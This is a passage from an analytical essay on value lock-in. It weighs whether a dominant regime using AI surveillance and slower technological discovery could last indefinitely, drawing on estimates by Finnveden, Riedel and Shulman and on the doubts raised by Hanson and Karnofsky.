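Slower discovery would do little to prolong a regime strong enough to survive any invention. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could be that strong, partly because it would have the resources to watch everyone who might build something dangerous.

In the most extreme version, one AI system would watch each person all the time. They estimate that the computing power of a human brain could be rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times annual world output at the time. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. At a sixfold rate, it would fall a hundredfold in about 26 years, reducing the cost to around 7% of that output. They also expect AI to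 make the world much richer, and think a regime could probably manage with far less surveillance.

The calculation shows that a slowdown could come too soon for the rulers. If progress in computing stopped while surveillance was still unaffordable, a regime trying to make itself permanent would lack one of its main tools. The rulers would benefit most from rapid progress until they are secure and very little after that.

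According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a dominant institution mainly has to prevent others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from settling parts of space beyond its control. They are least sure about computer security, since a single method of attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world than in one with many independent systems. Someone who discovered such a method would not need an army or a factory, so the regime's overwhelming economic strength would be less useful against them.

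Better AI could be another exception. The institution might rely on an older type of AI because that type's goals are more stable, and would then have to stop anyone from developing a superior one. That becomes easier as AI research slows, because an unauthorised laboratory would need much longer to gain a significant advantage. If discovery were slower, the regime's AI systems would also face fewer situations that its founders had not foreseen, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that technological progress by itself would often change the systems' goals.

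Dominance and slow discovery can therefore reinforce each other. But if dominance reduces the risk per doubling from 10% to 0.1%, slower discovery adds little, because the regime has more than a 99% chance of surviving either 5 or 8.3 doublings. Nobody knows whether dominance would reduce the risk that far, and if it does not, slower discovery still helps.

Slower discovery also reduces what rulers lose by banning research. If they stop invention while technology is growing by 2% a year, they give up a doubling every 35 years. After a thousand years of constant research effort, they would give up almost nothing in their lifetimes. Karnofsky suggests that governments may become more willing to freeze society once there is less left to improve. In the model with AI, a regime that survived its first thousand years and then enforced a complete ban would stay at 59% instead of falling to 42%,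 though it would still face the threats that return every year.

### Hanson's and Karnofsky's doubts

All of this assumes that technological change is what keeps a regime from lasting for ever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson doubts that AI would make values stable even if it never died. Companies, clubs, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last for ever, but in practice it deteriorates. Hanson also doubts that a single AI could suddenly outgrow all its rivals, which he considers the only scenario MacAskill offers that might let one power impose its values permanently.

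His examples are better evidence about existing organisations than about ones designed to resist change. Companies and nations consist of people, and each new generation brings its own views. A regime could keep an exact copy of its original AI system and consult it whenever it suspected that later copies had changed. No past government had this safeguard, though it would not show whether the original would make the judgements its makers intended in a very different world.

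Hanson develops the point about decay in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Large software programs become harder to change as programmers add features and adapt them to new hardware, until someone replaces them entirely. Legal codes also tend to become more tangled, and empires rise and fall. A world government might decay in the same way, because it would have no competitors to take over when it stopped working well. Hanson later added a reference to a 2023 study, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, on how premodern states became more vulnerable with age.

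Slower discovery might reduce one cause of this kind of decay, though it would not cure it. Programs that never have to run on new hardware need fewer changes, so their code has fewer chances to become tangled. Hanson's argument also suggests that a world government might itself slow discovery, since industries with very few competitors tend to innovate less. The slowdown would then come partly from the regime's own stagnation, and the regime would also face the decay he fears.

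Hanson has since become more worried about a permanent world government. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* considers futarchy, his proposal that people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He concedes that a world government that ran on futarchy and aimed to preserve itself might be quite effective at preventing rivals. His earlier doubts depend largely on a world government being as incompetent as governments are now.

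Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible but says he is "far from confident in the thinking". He expects technology will be able to remove most causes of change, including death, natural disasters and rulers' limited knowledge of what people are doing. He thinks it is least likely to remove competition between societies, because governments with very advanced technology could still attack and threaten each other.

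He gives some reasons why competition might end anyway. One power might get so far ahead that it takes over, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* similarly names world government, strong coordination between many powers, and a strong defensive advantage as the conditions that could stop competitive pressure.

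Slower discovery is not on either list. It could help preserve an agreement or a defensive advantage, since fewer inventions would upset it, but it would not create one. Where competition continues, Karnofsky thinks the most ambitious and aggressive beings might come to populate most of the galaxy. That could happen even with unchanging technology, because states can also compete over territory and resources.

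Hanson expects a civilisation that starts on Earth to meet aliens in roughly a billion years, so he does not think any regime could last for ever, even one that ruled the whole planet. Declining research productivity would limit how far ahead the aliens' technology could be. With β at 3, aliens who had done ten times as much research would have technology only about 2.2 times as advanced, and the outcome of a conflict might depend more on which side had more territory and machines.
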